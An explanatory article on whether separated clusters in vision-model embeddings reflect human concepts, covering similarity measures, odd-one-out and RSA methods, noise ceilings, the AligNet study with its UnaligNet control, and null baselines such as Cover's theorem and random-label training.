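# Does separating distinct things in a learned embedding show alignment with human concepts?

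## What do embedding, separation and human concept mean?

Neural networks that work with images or words convert each input into a long list of numbers called an embedding. A list of n numbers fixes a point in a space of n dimensions, so researchers can measure how far apart a network places any two inputs. Inputs that people regard as distinct, such as animals and furniture, often land in different regions of that space. Researchers frequently take this separation as a sign that the network has learned something like the human concepts of animal and furniture. Whether they are right depends on what separation measures and on what having a human concept involves.

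Lampinen and Greff (2025), in the Google DeepMind post *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do*, give the example of three photographs, of a fox, a starfish and a cat. Most people say the starfish is the odd one out, but for most vision models it is the cat, because their embeddings depend more on background colour and texture than on the kind of thing in the picture. Lampinen and Greff found similar errors in many vision models, including ones that are good at naming things. They note that a system that can identify hundreds of makes of car may still miss what a car has in common with an airplane. Their post accompanies AligNet, a study that retrained vision models on human-like answers to odd-one-out questions.

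### From an input to a point

An image network passes a picture through a stack of layers, each of which computes a new list of numbers from the previous one. In a classifier, the last layer holds one score for each label (dog, chair and so on), and researchers usually take the embedding from the layer just before it. *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2025), the AligNet paper, mostly uses a network whose embeddings have 768 numbers. It also uses SigLIP-So400m, a network that learned from pictures paired with text. SigLIP-So400m has one encoder for images and one for text, and each outputs 1,152 numbers. Training moves a picture and its matching text closer together in a shared space, where the phrase "a fox" and a photograph of a fox are both points.

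Each layer of a network provides a candidate embedding, so a phrase like "the model's embedding of a cat" always involves an unstated choice of layer. In *Human alignment of neural network representations*, Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022) compared a wide range of vision models with human similarity judgements and found that early layers matched people less well than late ones. For classifiers trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of over a million labelled photographs, they tried both the label scores and the layer before them and reported whichever did better.

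It hides a choice of measure too. The most familiar one is Euclidean distance, the straight line between two points x and y:

d(x, y) = √[(x₁ − y₁)² + (x₂ − y₂)² + … + (xₙ − yₙ)²]

Cosine similarity ignores how long the two vectors are and compares only their directions:

cos(x, y) = (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

Here x · y is the dot product (multiply the two lists entry by entry and add the results) and ‖x‖ is the length of x. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions.

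Cosine and distance can give different results for which things are most alike. For example, three things might have the embeddings A = (1, 2), B = (2, 4) and C = (2, 1). A is more similar to B by cosine, because the two point in the same direction and so have a cosine of 1, while the cosine of A and C is 0.8. But A is closer to C by distance, at about 1.4 compared with about 2.2 to B.

There is no settled convention for measuring distance in an embedding. *THINGSvision* describes a software package that extracts embeddings and offers several distances, including Euclidean, cosine and correlation. (Correlation is the cosine after subtracting from each vector its own average.) Muttenthaler and colleagues used the cosine in 2022 because it nearly always matched people's judgments at least as well as the dot product did. That is sensible if the aim is to give each model its best chance, but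 it means the measure was chosen partly for its agreement with people.

### What counts as separation

Researchers use the word "separation" for at least three properties, and an embedding can have one of them without the others.

Separation can mean visible clustering in a two-dimensional plot. Lampinen and Greff show two such plots of a vision model, with animals, food and furniture jumbled together before retraining and in distinct coloured clumps afterwards. They made the plots by principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the two directions along which the points vary most and discards the rest. Unless the plot stretches its axes, PCA can shrink a gap between points but cannot widen it, so clumps that lie apart on the page also lie apart in the embedding. But groups that overlap on the page may be well apart along one of the hundreds of discarded directions. Other plotting methods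 don't guarantee even that clumps that lie apart on the page lie apart in the embedding. Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, treat two-dimensional arrangements as a way to get an intuitive sense of the data, and leave firm conclusions to statistical tests on the full set of distances.

A second property is that distances between groups exceed distances within them. To measure it, average the distance over all pairs that straddle two groups, average it over all pairs inside a group, and divide:

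separation ratio = (mean distance between groups) / (mean distance within groups)

A ratio of 1 means the grouping makes no difference to distance. The ratio is more informative than the raw gap, because multiplying every embedding by two would double the gap without changing the relative distances. Muttenthaler and colleagues make the same point in the AligNet paper, where they measure how far a pair of images has moved relative to the movement of all other pairs.

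Two groups are linearly separable if a flat boundary (a line in two dimensions, a hyperplane in more) can divide them with no member on the wrong side. In symbols, there is a vector w and a number b such that w · x + b is positive when x is the embedding of any animal and negative when x is the embedding of any piece of furniture. Researchers test for this with a probe, a small classifier trained on the embeddings without changing the network.

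Two groups can be linearly separable without having a high separation ratio, and the reverse is also possible. If the animals are spread evenly along a line ten units long, and the furniture along a parallel line one unit away, a boundary halfway between the lines sorts every item correctly. Yet the separation ratio is only about 1.08, since most animals are far closer to some piece of furniture than to most other animals. If the groups instead form two tight, distant clumps in a plane, placing a single chair in the middle of the animals hardly changes the ratio, but no straight line can then sort the groups without error. Probes also capture less detail than distances because, as Nili and colleagues point out, a classifier's accuracy stops at 100%, while the distance between the groups can keep growing.

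### The odd-one-out task

The fox, starfish and cat come from a test that psychologists have used for decades. A person sees three items and picks the one least like the other two, which implies that those two are the most similar pair. People do not have to rate similarity with a number or agree on what "7 out of 10" means.

Researchers compute the odd one out for a vision model, which does not choose one itself. They take the model's embeddings of the three images and calculate the pairwise similarities S(fox, cat), S(fox, starfish) and S(cat, starfish). The item outside the most similar pair is the odd one out. For the models in the example, S(fox, starfish) is the largest, so the odd one out is the cat. A model's odd-one-out accuracy is the share of triplets on which this item matches the one people chose, and guessing would score one in three. Because the procedure is only arithmetic,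 researchers can run it as often as they like. *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (2024) reports 20 million triplets for a single network.

The rule discards the margin. To keep it, researchers turn the three similarities into probabilities with a function called the softmax. For items i, j and k, the probability that i and j form the most similar pair is

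p(i, j) = exp(Sᵢⱼ/τ) / [exp(Sᵢⱼ/τ) + exp(Sᵢₖ/τ) + exp(Sⱼₖ/τ)]

The temperature τ sets how sharply the probabilities favour the largest similarity. Suppose a model's similarities are 0.6 for fox and starfish, 0.5 for fox and cat, and 0.3 for starfish and cat. With τ = 1, the probabilities are 0.38, 0.34 and 0.28, close to a three-way tie. With τ = 0.1, they are 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04. The cat is the odd one out in both cases, but a near tie describes the model's arrangement of the three animals differently from a firm choice. The softmax probabilities let researchers compare either result with how evenly people split.

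People's answers also depend on what they think the question is. In *Disentangling objects' contextual associations from perceptual and conceptual attributes*, separate groups judged triplets drawn from the same 190 objects, one group by how the objects look, another by what they are for, and another by where one would find them. When people aren't told which criterion to use, they mix them. The instructions in the AligNet experiments explicitly allowed participants to go by meaning or by appearance. Sorting the fox with the starfish because of the background is therefore a possible answer, though not the one most people give.

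### Comparing whole tables of similarity

Three items are too few to show much about a category. To compare a model with people over many items, researchers fill in a similarity matrix for each, a square table with a row and a column for every item and a similarity in every cell. They can easily compute the model's similarities from its embedding, but they have to infer people's similarities from what people do. They may ask people to rate how similar items are, arrange pictures on a screen so that similar ones lie close together, or pick the odd one out.

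The largest collection of such choices uses THINGS, a database of 1,854 everyday objects with photographs. *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations* reports that covering every possible triplet would take 1.06 billion judgements. However, 1.46 million were enough to fit a human embedding with 49 dimensions, many of them easy to name (colourful, animal-related). The embedding predicted new choices about as well as possible, given how much people disagree. The collection has since grown to 4.7 million judgements.

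Representational similarity analysis (RSA) then compares the two tables. Each table is symmetric, so the researcher lists the cells from one half of each and correlates the model's list with the human one. RSA is attractive because, as *Representational geometry* explains, researchers don't have to work out which unit in one system corresponds to which unit in the other. A brain region with thousands of measurement points and a network layer with 768 numbers yield tables of the same size if they receive the same pictures.

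The usual correlation is Spearman's, which uses only the rank order of the similarities, because there is no reason to expect cosines to increase linearly with ratings. The invented example below has four items and therefore six pairs.

| Pair | Person's rating (0–10) | Model's cosine |
|---|---|---|
| cat, dog | 9 | 0.90 |
| chair, table | 8 | 0.70 |
| dog, chair | 4 | 0.30 |
| cat, chair | 3 | 0.20 |
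| dog, table | 2 | 0.40 |
| cat, table | 1 | 0.10 |

The two columns rank the pairs in nearly the same order, except for the dog and table pair, and their Spearman correlation is 0.83. If the model had kept the top two pairs in place but reversed the person's order for the other four, the correlation would still be 0.43, entirely because the model kept animals with animals and furniture with furniture.

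Nili and colleagues found a related problem in a simulation where they knew the true answer. They built artificial data with broad groups and finer structure inside the groups, and scored several candidate tables against it. Under Spearman's correlation, two candidates that contained only group membership scored higher than the true table. They recommend using another rank correlation, Kendall's τ_A, whenever a candidate predicts many exact ties. Network embeddings rarely produce exact ties, so this advice applies mainly to purely categorical models.

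### The noise ceiling

A model cannot match everyone's answers because people disagree. Nearly everyone picks the candelabra as the odd one out from a cat, a dog and a candelabra, but answers vary for a knife, a table and a candelabra. To measure this disagreement in THINGS, researchers collected 25 answers to each of 1,000 random triplets, and Muttenthaler and colleagues give the resulting ceiling as 67.22%. Even a model that always predicted the most common answer would miss about a third of individual choices. A model that scores 60% is therefore only about seven points below the ceiling.

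A model can exceed some ceilings. For their own set of triplets, the AligNet researchers had five answers per triplet. They compared each person's answer with the majority answer of the other four and averaged the results. This ceiling is the score of a typical individual, so a model that reliably gives the majority answer can score higher. The ceiling also depends heavily on the images. It was 61.92% when the three images came from three broadly different categories, and 89.21% when two came from one category and the third from another.

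RSA has its own version. Nili and colleagues correlate each person's table with the average table in two ways. Including that person in the average gives a figure that is slightly too high, and leaving them out gives one that is slightly too low. The best possible model should score between the two. A model that scores below this range needs improvement. If a model reaches the range but the range itself is low, the experiment needs better data.

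### What psychologists mean by a concept

In psychology, a concept is roughly whatever a person uses to treat different things as the same kind of thing. Four features of concepts matter when comparing them with embeddings.

Someone with the concept of a bird can tell birds from other things, including birds they have never seen. Concepts also have better and worse examples. People judge a robin to be a more typical bird than a penguin, although they know that both are birds. Psychologists measure this typicality by asking people for ratings, as Hebart and colleagues did in 2020 for 27 broad categories of THINGS objects. *Getting aligned on representational alignment*, by Sucholutsky, Muttenthaler and colleagues, reproduces part of that work.

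Concepts also come in levels. Two golden retrievers share a subordinate category, golden retriever. A poodle and a golden retriever share only the basic category, dog. An owl and a poodle share only the superordinate category, animal, and an owl and a truck do not share even that. The clumps in DeepMind's plots (animals, food and furniture) are all superordinate categories.

Concepts also support inference. Most people who were told that poodles have some unfamiliar organ would expect golden retrievers to have it too, would be less sure about owls, and would not consider trucks. Much of the practical use of a concept is in applying what one knows about some members of a category to others. Philosophers have proposed further conditions for having a concept but disagree about which are essential.

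Three kinds of agreement between a model and people, each a matter of degree, need separate names. Label alignment is agreement between a model's outputs and the labels that people give, such as "cat" for a photograph of a cat. Representational alignment is agreement between the similarity structure inside a model and that of people, which the odd-one-out task and RSA measure. Concept alignment, the most demanding of the three, requires a model to sort, grade, relate, use and extend a category as people do. These terms are not standard. Sucholutsky and colleagues, in the 2025 version of their survey, list "concept(ual) alignment" as one of several names for representational alignment. That usage makes it easy to mistake a finding about distances for one about concepts.

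## What did the AligNet study find when it aligned vision models with human judgements?

AligNet brought the embeddings of several vision models much closer to human similarity judgements, with the largest gains in how broad categories relate to one another. Muttenthaler and colleagues fitted one model, the teacher, to people's odd-one-out choices. They then used the teacher to label millions of new image triplets and trained other models, the students, on those labels. Only part of the improvement came from the human judgements, and the rest came from the training procedure. This affects whether the separated groups are evidence of human concepts.

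### Fitting the teacher to people

The human data are the 4.7 million THINGS judgements, which 12,340 people made about 1,854 objects, each shown in a single photograph. When Muttenthaler and colleagues trained two of their models directly on THINGS, the models nearly always became worse at learning ImageNet classes from a single example. They also matched people's THINGS choices less well than models trained through AligNet did, because they had overfitted to the small set of photographs.

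So the researchers left the teacher's network alone and adjusted only its output. The teacher is SigLIP-So400m, the image-text network whose embeddings have 1,152 numbers. They replaced each embedding x with

x′ = Wx + b

where W is a table of 1,152 × 1,152 numbers and b is a list of 1,152. This is an affine map, which can stretch, shrink, rotate or shift the whole space but cannot bend it. If one direction in the embedding tracks background colour and another tracks whether a thing is alive, the map can shrink the first and stretch the second. The similarity of two objects is then the dot product of their mapped embeddings.

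To stop W from changing more than it needs to, the training adds a penalty:

λ‖W − w̄I‖²

Here w̄ is the mean of W's diagonal entries, I is the identity matrix, and λ is the penalty's weight. The penalty is zero when W scales every direction equally, which leaves each image's nearest neighbours unchanged. The teacher therefore keeps much of what SigLIP had learned about small differences, such as those between dog breeds, while training on the THINGS data rearranges the broader layout.

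A THINGS answer records which item a person picked but not how close the decision was. To estimate this, Muttenthaler and colleagues used a statistical model called VICE, which gives each object a mean and a variance on each of its dimensions. They drew 50 sets of positions from these distributions, calculated the softmax probabilities for every triplet in each set, and averaged them to get soft labels, such as 70% for one pair, 20% for another and 10% for the third. Training on these labels raised the teacher's THINGS accuracy from 44.24% to 61.70%. The AligNet paper puts the noise ceiling at 66.67%, rather than 67.22%.

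The affine map in AligNet's teacher model adapts one that several of the same researchers published in 2023. The new parts are the soft labels and the method for transferring the teacher's similarities to other models. BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute that took part in the project, therefore overstates AligNet's novelty when it describes it as the first approach to integrate human semantic structures into image models.

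### Passing the similarities to the students

Muttenthaler and colleagues ran about 1.28 million ImageNet photographs through the teacher and grouped the resulting embeddings by k-means clustering, which uses no category labels. K-means places k centres in the space, assigns each point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats the last two steps until little changes. The researchers then drew ten million triplets, each with two images from one cluster and one from another, and labelled them with the teacher's softmax probabilities.

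The students learn to reproduce those probabilities. For each triplet, the loss is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the teacher's probabilities p and the student's probabilities q, summed over the three possible pairs:

KL = Σ p · log(p / q)

The loss is zero when the teacher and student agree. If the teacher gives the three pairs probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05, and the student gives them 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, the loss is about 0.35. Training lowers it by making the first pair more similar relative to the other two. A further penalty keeps the student's weights near their starting values to preserve its earlier skills.

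All the students are vision transformers (ViTs), a common kind of image network, and they differ mainly in their earlier training. ViT-S, ViT-B and ViT-L (small, base and large) were trained to classify images using ImageNet's 1,000 labels. DINOv1 and DINOv2 were trained on images without labels, CapPa was trained to write captions, and a smaller SigLIP was trained to match images with text.

Alignment brought every student model closer to human judgements. Their accuracies on THINGS rose to between 59.44% and 62.54%, from as low as 34.84%. For an older experiment in which people arranged pictures of objects on a screen, the Spearman correlation between ViT-B's similarities and theirs rose from 0.06 to 0.75. Within categories, alignment helped match people's similarity ratings for pairs of animals or cars, but made no apparent difference for pairs of fruits, vegetables or pieces of furniture.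 Muttenthaler and colleagues suspect this is because THINGS contains more animals and vehicles.

### Three levels of judgement

None of those older datasets separates broad distinctions from fine ones, so the researchers collected a new dataset called Levels. They recruited 508 people online and kept data from 473 after excluding those who failed easy check questions, often ran out of time or didn't finish. Each person judged 330 triplets of ImageNet photographs, and five people judged each triplet.

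Coarse triplets show three images from different categories, fine-grained triplets show three from the same category, and class-boundary triplets show two from one category and one from another. A model's score is how often it picks the same odd one out as the majority of people, which would happen one third of the time by chance.

| Triplets | Human-to-human score | Students before alignment | Students after alignment |
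|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 61.92% | 35.45–57.38% | 65.70–68.60% |
| Fine-grained | 65.92% | 40.75–62.92% | 58.93–62.92% |
| Class-boundary | 89.21% | 70.37–93.67% | 93.09–94.24% |

These ranges come from the detailed results in the preprint's supplement. The main text gives the coarse ranges as 36.09–57.38% and 65.70–68.56%, which exclude ViT-L's scores.

Alignment helped most with coarse triplets, as Muttenthaler and colleagues had expected. The fine-grained gains were smaller, and DINOv1, which already had the best fine-grained score, stayed at 62.92%. Any fine-grained gain is surprising, since random THINGS triplets almost never contain three things of the same kind. The researchers suggest that the small differences the teacher model already captured combined well with the broad structure it had learned from human judgements.

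Before alignment, class-boundary scores differed by kind of model. The supervised classifiers and the image-text model already scored between 81.96% and 93.67%, near or above the human score, while CapPa scored 70.37%. After alignment, all seven models scored within about one percentage point of each other.

### Separate classes with no sensible relations between them

Before alignment, ViT-L had the highest class-boundary score of any model (93.67%) and the lowest coarse score (35.45%). It separated classes as well as people do, but its score on how broad groups relate to one another was barely above chance.

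Class-boundary triplets test almost exactly what ViT-L had learned, which is to tell ImageNet classes apart. Its training treats all wrong labels as equally wrong, so it doesn't directly teach the model to place a lizard nearer to a fish than to a salad. In the original ViT-B, lizards lay near some plants and fruits with similar colours, textures or backgrounds. Knowing only how cleanly ViT-L separates lizards from salads is not enough to tell whether it places lizards with other animals.

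Some models' embeddings already contained the broad relations, which only needed more weight. When Muttenthaler and colleagues fitted only an affine map to SigLIP's embeddings, its coarse score rose from 46.88% to 68.17%, nearly the 68.47% it reached with full AligNet training. With the same change, ViT-L reached only 41.84%. A low coarse score can therefore mean that an embedding lacks information about broad categories, or that it contains this information but other differences outweigh it.

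A model can also match human similarity judgements without being good at recognition. The researchers trained a ViT-B from random weights using only AligNet triplets. It did nearly as well as the other students on THINGS, but when it had to learn ImageNet classes from one example each, its accuracy was only about 27%, compared with 56% for the aligned SigLIP model of the same size.

### What a score above the human ceiling means

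All seven aligned models scored above the human-to-human figure on coarse and class-boundary triplets. That figure is the score of a typical individual, which a model can beat by always giving the most popular answer, so the higher scores do not mean that the models understand the categories better than people do.

Suppose that on every triplet 60% of people would pick the truck and 40% the lamp. A model that always picks the truck will match the majority of five people about 68% of the time. A person from the same population will match the majority of four others about 53% of the time, if a coin toss settles ties. The model scores 15 points higher than the person simply because it always gives the more common answer.

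On coarse triplets, the aligned models are closer to the average answer than a typical person is, which is a real achievement for a model that began near chance. But 61.92% is not the highest possible score, and even the best aligned model disagrees with the majority on almost a third of coarse triplets. Some of those misses are probably harmless, because five other people could easily have produced a different majority.

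Whether models can agree with people more than people agree with each other also depends on the kind of agreement. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026) compares the errors that people and models make when images are distorted. None of the tested models comes close to matching people's errors as well as people match each other's.

### Response times, new tasks and Gemini

Levels also records how long people took to answer. The median was 2.04 seconds for class-boundary triplets, 3.07 for fine-grained ones and 3.25 for coarse ones. For each model, the researchers computed the entropy of the three pair probabilities, a measure of uncertainty that is highest in a three-way tie and zero when one pair has all the probability. On coarse triplets, the correlation between the original models' uncertainty and people's response times ranged from −0.014 to 0.184. It was much higher after alignment,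 but the preprint is inconsistent about how much. The main text gives 0.479 to 0.506 for coarse triplets, while the supplement gives values close to 0.4 for coarse triplets and close to 0.5 for class-boundary ones.

Lampinen and Greff call this a strong correlation and describe it as a form of human-like uncertainty. However, even a correlation of 0.5 leaves most of the variation in response times unexplained, and the teacher model was trained on estimates of human uncertainty. The correlation is still good evidence that the student models learned some of this uncertainty from the teacher, because none of the models were trained on response times.

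Alignment also improved performance on ordinary vision tasks. To test one-shot learning, Muttenthaler and colleagues trained a probe on each model's frozen embeddings with a single labelled image per class. Accuracy rose in 32 of 40 combinations of model and dataset, and DINOv2 reached 2.7 times its earlier accuracy on a dataset of pet breeds. BREEDS, a set of four benchmarks, tests whether a probe can recognise subclasses it wasn't trained on, such as poodles after learning "dog" from dalmatians and schnauzers. Every model improved on all four. On ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that models tend to misclassify, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points. Results were more mixed for corrupted images and for drawings or sculptures, where SigLIP became slightly worse.

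Those gains suggest that the new arrangement is more than cosmetic. A probe trained on dalmatians would be unlikely to do better on poodles if the embedding only looked tidier.

The researchers also used Levels to test two of Google's Gemini models, which process both images and language. They asked each model in words which of three images was least similar to the others, so the test measures the models' answers rather than their embeddings. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 61.3% on coarse triplets, 61.3% on fine-grained ones and 89.9% at class boundaries. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 55.0%, 58.8% and 89.2%. Muttenthaler and colleagues conclude that both models do substantially worse than the aligned students. Both do score substantially lower on coarse triplets and a few points lower at class boundaries, but Gemini 2.5 Pro's fine-grained score is higher than those of five of the seven aligned students.

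### Did the hierarchy emerge without supervision?

The best-known result is a pair of PCA plots in which animals, food and furniture are jumbled before alignment and grouped afterwards. The left plot shows ViT-B before alignment, when it already matched the human answer on 88.73% of class-boundary triplets and its classes were well separated. The broad categories look jumbled because they did not dominate the two directions plotted, not because the embedding lacked structure.

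After alignment, the first 5 to 15 components account for more of the total variation than before. The fuller plots in the preprint show less tidy groups than the plot in the blog post. Animals and food are clearly separate from human-made objects, but furniture, musical instruments and clothes are still crowded together.

Muttenthaler and colleagues measured the reorganisation by tracking how the distance between pairs of images changed, relative to all other changes. In ViT-B, two images from the same subordinate category (two golden retrievers, say) moved closer by 1.73 standard deviations on average. Two images from the same basic category moved closer by 1.51, and two from the same superordinate category by 0.75. Images from different superordinate categories moved apart by 0.40. The changes follow the order of the human hierarchy, which a plot of coloured clusters alone would not show.

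Lampinen and Greff conclude that the students acquired this organisation "without being explicitly supervised to do so". The Max Planck Society's *Artificial intelligence that mimics human thinking* similarly reports that AligNet can transfer hierarchical structures "without explicit hierarchical training". Both are right in the narrow sense that the loss contains no category names and nobody gave the students a hierarchy of categories such as animals and furniture.

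But the training does reward separation. The clusters come from the teacher's embedding, so the two images in a triplet that share a cluster will usually be the teacher's most similar pair. Lowering the loss therefore mostly means pulling members of a cluster together and pushing clusters apart. Muttenthaler and colleagues acknowledge this, writing that their procedure "embeds this global structure at two levels", in the choice of triplets and in the soft labels. They call the groups "superordinate clusters" in their methods section.

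The study's comparisons suggest that much of the improvement comes from the clusters. Students trained on random triplets had consistently and substantially lower one-shot accuracy. Students trained on triplets chosen with the real ImageNet labels did no better than those trained on clusters, so the clusters were about as useful as labels for this purpose. The teacher had learned from text that people wrote about pictures before it learned from THINGS. The students more likely copied a hierarchy from the teacher than developed one on their own.

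The result is still informative. Two images either share a cluster or don't, and that alone can't produce four levels in the right order. The finer order must come from the soft labels or from the student models' earlier training. This doesn't answer the objection that copying a teacher is just another way of fitting human labels, but the study includes a control that shows how much the human judgements contributed.

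### What changes without the human judgements

The control, UnaligNet, uses the same SigLIP teacher, triplet selection method, loss and students as AligNet, but leaves out the affine map fitted to THINGS. It therefore uses no human odd-one-out judgements. The clusters also change, because they come from the teacher's embedding, which the map no longer transforms. The coarse Levels scores show the effect of leaving out the map.

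| Student | Original | UnaligNet | AligNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 40.08% | 58.82% | 67.09% |
| ViT-B | 36.10% | 56.15% | 67.72% |
| ViT-L | 35.45% | 57.75% | 68.60% |
| CapPa | 42.99% | 53.55% | 66.06% |
| DINOv1 | 52.44% | 55.86% | 65.70% |
| DINOv2 | 57.38% | 49.37% | 68.56% |
| SigLIP | 46.88% | 51.72% | 68.47% |

For the three supervised classifiers, about two thirds of the improvement came from copying a better teacher, without any THINGS judgements. For DINOv1 and SigLIP, copying accounted for only about a quarter, and DINOv2 got worse until the human judgements were added. No UnaligNet student reached 60%, while every AligNet student passed 65%, so the human data clearly matter for agreement with people.

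The human judgements matter less for the practical benefits. Muttenthaler and colleagues found that one-shot accuracy differed much less between AligNet and UnaligNet than between AligNet and the original models, so human-like concepts can't be credited with the whole one-shot gain. The human judgements still helped in 80 of 110 combinations of model and dataset, a small but statistically significant advantage.

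UnaligNet also rearranged ViT-B differently. Images from the same superordinate category moved closer together, by about 0.83 standard deviations, while the distance between images from different superordinate categories hardly changed. But images from the same basic category moved apart by 1.45 standard deviations, and those from the same subordinate category by 1.78. So, relative to other distances, the procedure draws different kinds of animal somewhat closer together without any human judgements, but spreads out the images within each kind. This version of ViT-B still matched the human answer on 91.68% of class-boundary triplets, so the kinds remain distinct.

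Muttenthaler and colleagues then tested which of the two versions of ViT-B agreed more with people's judgements. Within each ImageNet category, they found the pairs of images on which the two versions differed most. They kept the 100 pairs to which AligNet assigned a much higher similarity than UnaligNet did, and the 100 to which it assigned a much lower one. Some of these pairs show the same kind of thing (golf carts, red pandas or tape players) in different styles, such as one photograph in colour and one in black and white. Forty-nine people rated how similar the content of each pair was on a five-point scale.

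All 49 raters gave higher average ratings to the pairs that AligNet treated as more similar. The correlation between human ratings and the model's similarities was 0.641 for AligNet and −0.122 (not statistically significant) for UnaligNet.

This is strong evidence that the human judgements pushed the embedding towards content and away from style. However, the researchers had told participants to ignore superficial visual features, so a model sensitive to style was bound to do badly. They had also chosen the pairs on which the two versions disagreed most, so a high correlation for one version made a low correlation for the other very likely, and neither correlation measures how the models would do on ordinary pairs. Both images in each pair came from the same category, so the experiment did not directly test the separation of animals from furniture.

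### Coarse groups without similarity judgements

A later experiment suggests that broad grouping alone can produce high similarity scores. In *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models*, Mehta and Bonner (2026) trained simple networks to sort ImageNet into only eight classes. They made the classes from the embeddings of an existing network such as CLIP, which had learned from pictures and text. They found the three directions along which the images varied most and split the images at the median of each, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 groups.

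The researchers used representational similarity analysis (RSA) to compare these networks with human similarity judgements from THINGS. The network trained on eight CLIP-derived classes scored higher than every pretrained model they tested, including CLIP. For 82% of the objects, it also matched people better than the same network trained on the usual 1,000 labels. Networks trained on eight classes defined by hand (natural or artificial, small or large, indoor or outdoor) also beat the 1,000-label version. None of these networks was trained on human similarity judgements.

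These networks learned nothing directly about how one dog differs from another, and Mehta and Bonner accept that fine recognition needs further training. The networks can still score highly by getting the broad groups right, because most pairs among the 1,854 objects come from different categories. Mehta and Bonner's breakdown by category has the same problem, since it compares each object with all the others and not only with those in its own category. A high correlation on THINGS is therefore weak evidence that a model shares people's finer judgements. Levels is more informative because it scores the coarse and fine-grained triplets separately.

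The eight groups have to be sensible. When Mehta and Bonner split the images by raw pixel values, the resulting networks matched activity in high-level visual cortex less well than an untrained network. CLIP's main directions also reflect the text it learned from, so its eight classes carry some human influence.

### Limits and a follow-up

Muttenthaler and colleagues name several limits. Similarity judgements may vary systematically between individuals and cultures, which a single average embedding cannot represent. The Levels participants were all aged 18 to 50 and fluent in English. Human judgements also contain errors and contradictions, so a perfect match with them may not always be desirable in a technical system. The models also do not account for context or higher-order relations (relations between relations).

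Several of the same researchers have since studied context in *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2026). They used an existing set of judgements in which people saw a central picture surrounded by eight others and chose the two most similar to it. They turned each choice into triplets, with the central picture as context. The data are independent of THINGS and Levels, although the photographs again come from ImageNet.

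Aligning the models with AligNet still improved their accuracy, from 38.6% to 57.9% for ViT, from 47.1% to 57.1% for SigLIP, and from 53.6% to 57.7% for DINOv2. None of these models used the central picture. Born and colleagues then added a component that uses it as context to adjust how much each direction in the embedding counts. With this component, the aligned models reached 67.2% to 68.7%, about nine points more than with an extra affine map that ignored context.

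One triplet shows a dog, a canoe and a cart with a horse. Without context, the model groups the canoe with the cart because both are vehicles, which makes the dog the odd one out. When a central picture of a deer provides context, people choose the canoe as the odd one out, and so does the context-sensitive model, which now groups the horse and cart with the dog. AligNet produces fixed embeddings, so the position of the horse and cart photograph can't change with context.

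## How much separation appears without any shared concept?

Any embedding with enough dimensions separates some groups, and training can separate groups whose members have nothing in common. Separation is evidence of a shared concept only if it exceeds a null baseline, the score obtained when no shared concept can be present. Researchers estimate this baseline by repeating the measurement with random labels, random groups or an untrained network. The right baseline depends on whether the separation is seen in boundaries, distances or plots, because each can show strong separation without a shared concept for different reasons.

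### How many points a flat boundary can split

If three points in a plane don't lie on one line, a straight line can divide them into any two groups. With four points at the corners of a square, this fails for 2 of the 16 possible groupings, the two that pair opposite corners. In 1965 the information theorist Thomas Cover published a general formula for N points in d dimensions. If a coin toss assigns each point to one of two groups, the chance that a flat boundary can divide the groups without error is

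P(N, d) = 2^(1−N) × [C(N−1, 0) + C(N−1, 1) + … + C(N−1, d)]

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. This is also the chance that N − 1 tosses of a fair coin give at most d heads. As the blog post *Linear separability* (2015) explains, the formula needs no assumption about how the points are distributed. It only requires them to be in general position, which rules out coincidences such as three points on a line.

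The chance falls steeply once the number of points is large enough. For an embedding of 768 numbers, the size that AligNet mostly uses, the formula gives these values:

| Number of points | Chance that a random split is separable |
|---|---|
| 769 or fewer | 1 |
| 1,400 | 0.9999 |
| 1,538 | 0.5 |
| 1,700 | 0.00004 |
| 1,854 | about 10⁻¹³ |

A perfect boundary between 300 animals and 300 pieces of furniture in 768 dimensions is therefore not evidence of a shared concept by itself, because every other split of the same 600 images has one too. A perfect boundary through an even split of all 1,854 objects in THINGS would be very unlikely by chance with 768 dimensions. But the embeddings of AligNet's teacher have 1,152 dimensions, and a random split of the 1,854 objects would fail to be separable there less than once in 10²⁵ tries.

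Cover's formula applies to splits that assign each point to a group by coin toss, so the two groups are usually about the same size. Most categories set a small group against everything else, and a small group is easier to separate. Suppose 1,854 points lie in random directions in 768 dimensions, each at a distance of 1 from the origin. The sum of ten randomly chosen points' vectors has a dot product of about 1 with each of the ten and about 0 with any other point, with a standard deviation of about 0.11 in both cases. A boundary at 0.5 will then separate the ten points from the other 1,844 about 99 times in 100.

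Real embeddings can separate fewer arbitrary groupings than this, because images tend to vary mainly along a much smaller number of directions. Cover's numbers therefore show what is possible but don't predict how a particular network will behave. Testing the probe on items it was not trained on helps identify separation that reflects no shared concept, because a boundary fitted to random labels sorts new items no better than guessing. How much can be concluded from separability thus depends on the number of items and on the probe's accuracy on items it has not seen.

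### Training on labels that mean nothing

A network can also learn to separate meaningless groups by changing the embedding itself. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) replaced the labels of training images with random ones and trained standard networks as usual. On CIFAR10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, a version of the Inception network reached 100% accuracy on the random labels and 9.78% on new images, about what guessing would give. The same network trained on the real labels also reached 100% in training, but scored 85.75% on new images.

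The final layer of such a network is a linear classifier, so perfect training accuracy means that a flat boundary separates any two groups in the last embedding, even though the members of each group share only a randomly assigned label. At a larger scale, a network learned 95.20% of about a million random labels drawn from ImageNet's 1,000 categories. Networks also fitted labels for images of pure noise, and did so sooner than for photographs with random labels. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because noise images differ more from each other than photographs of the same kind of thing do, which makes them easier to separate into arbitrary groups.

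*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) notes that training error is low with both real and random labels, and that only the error on new images distinguishes the two cases. A plot of training images, coloured by the labels the network learned, could show clean groups in either case.

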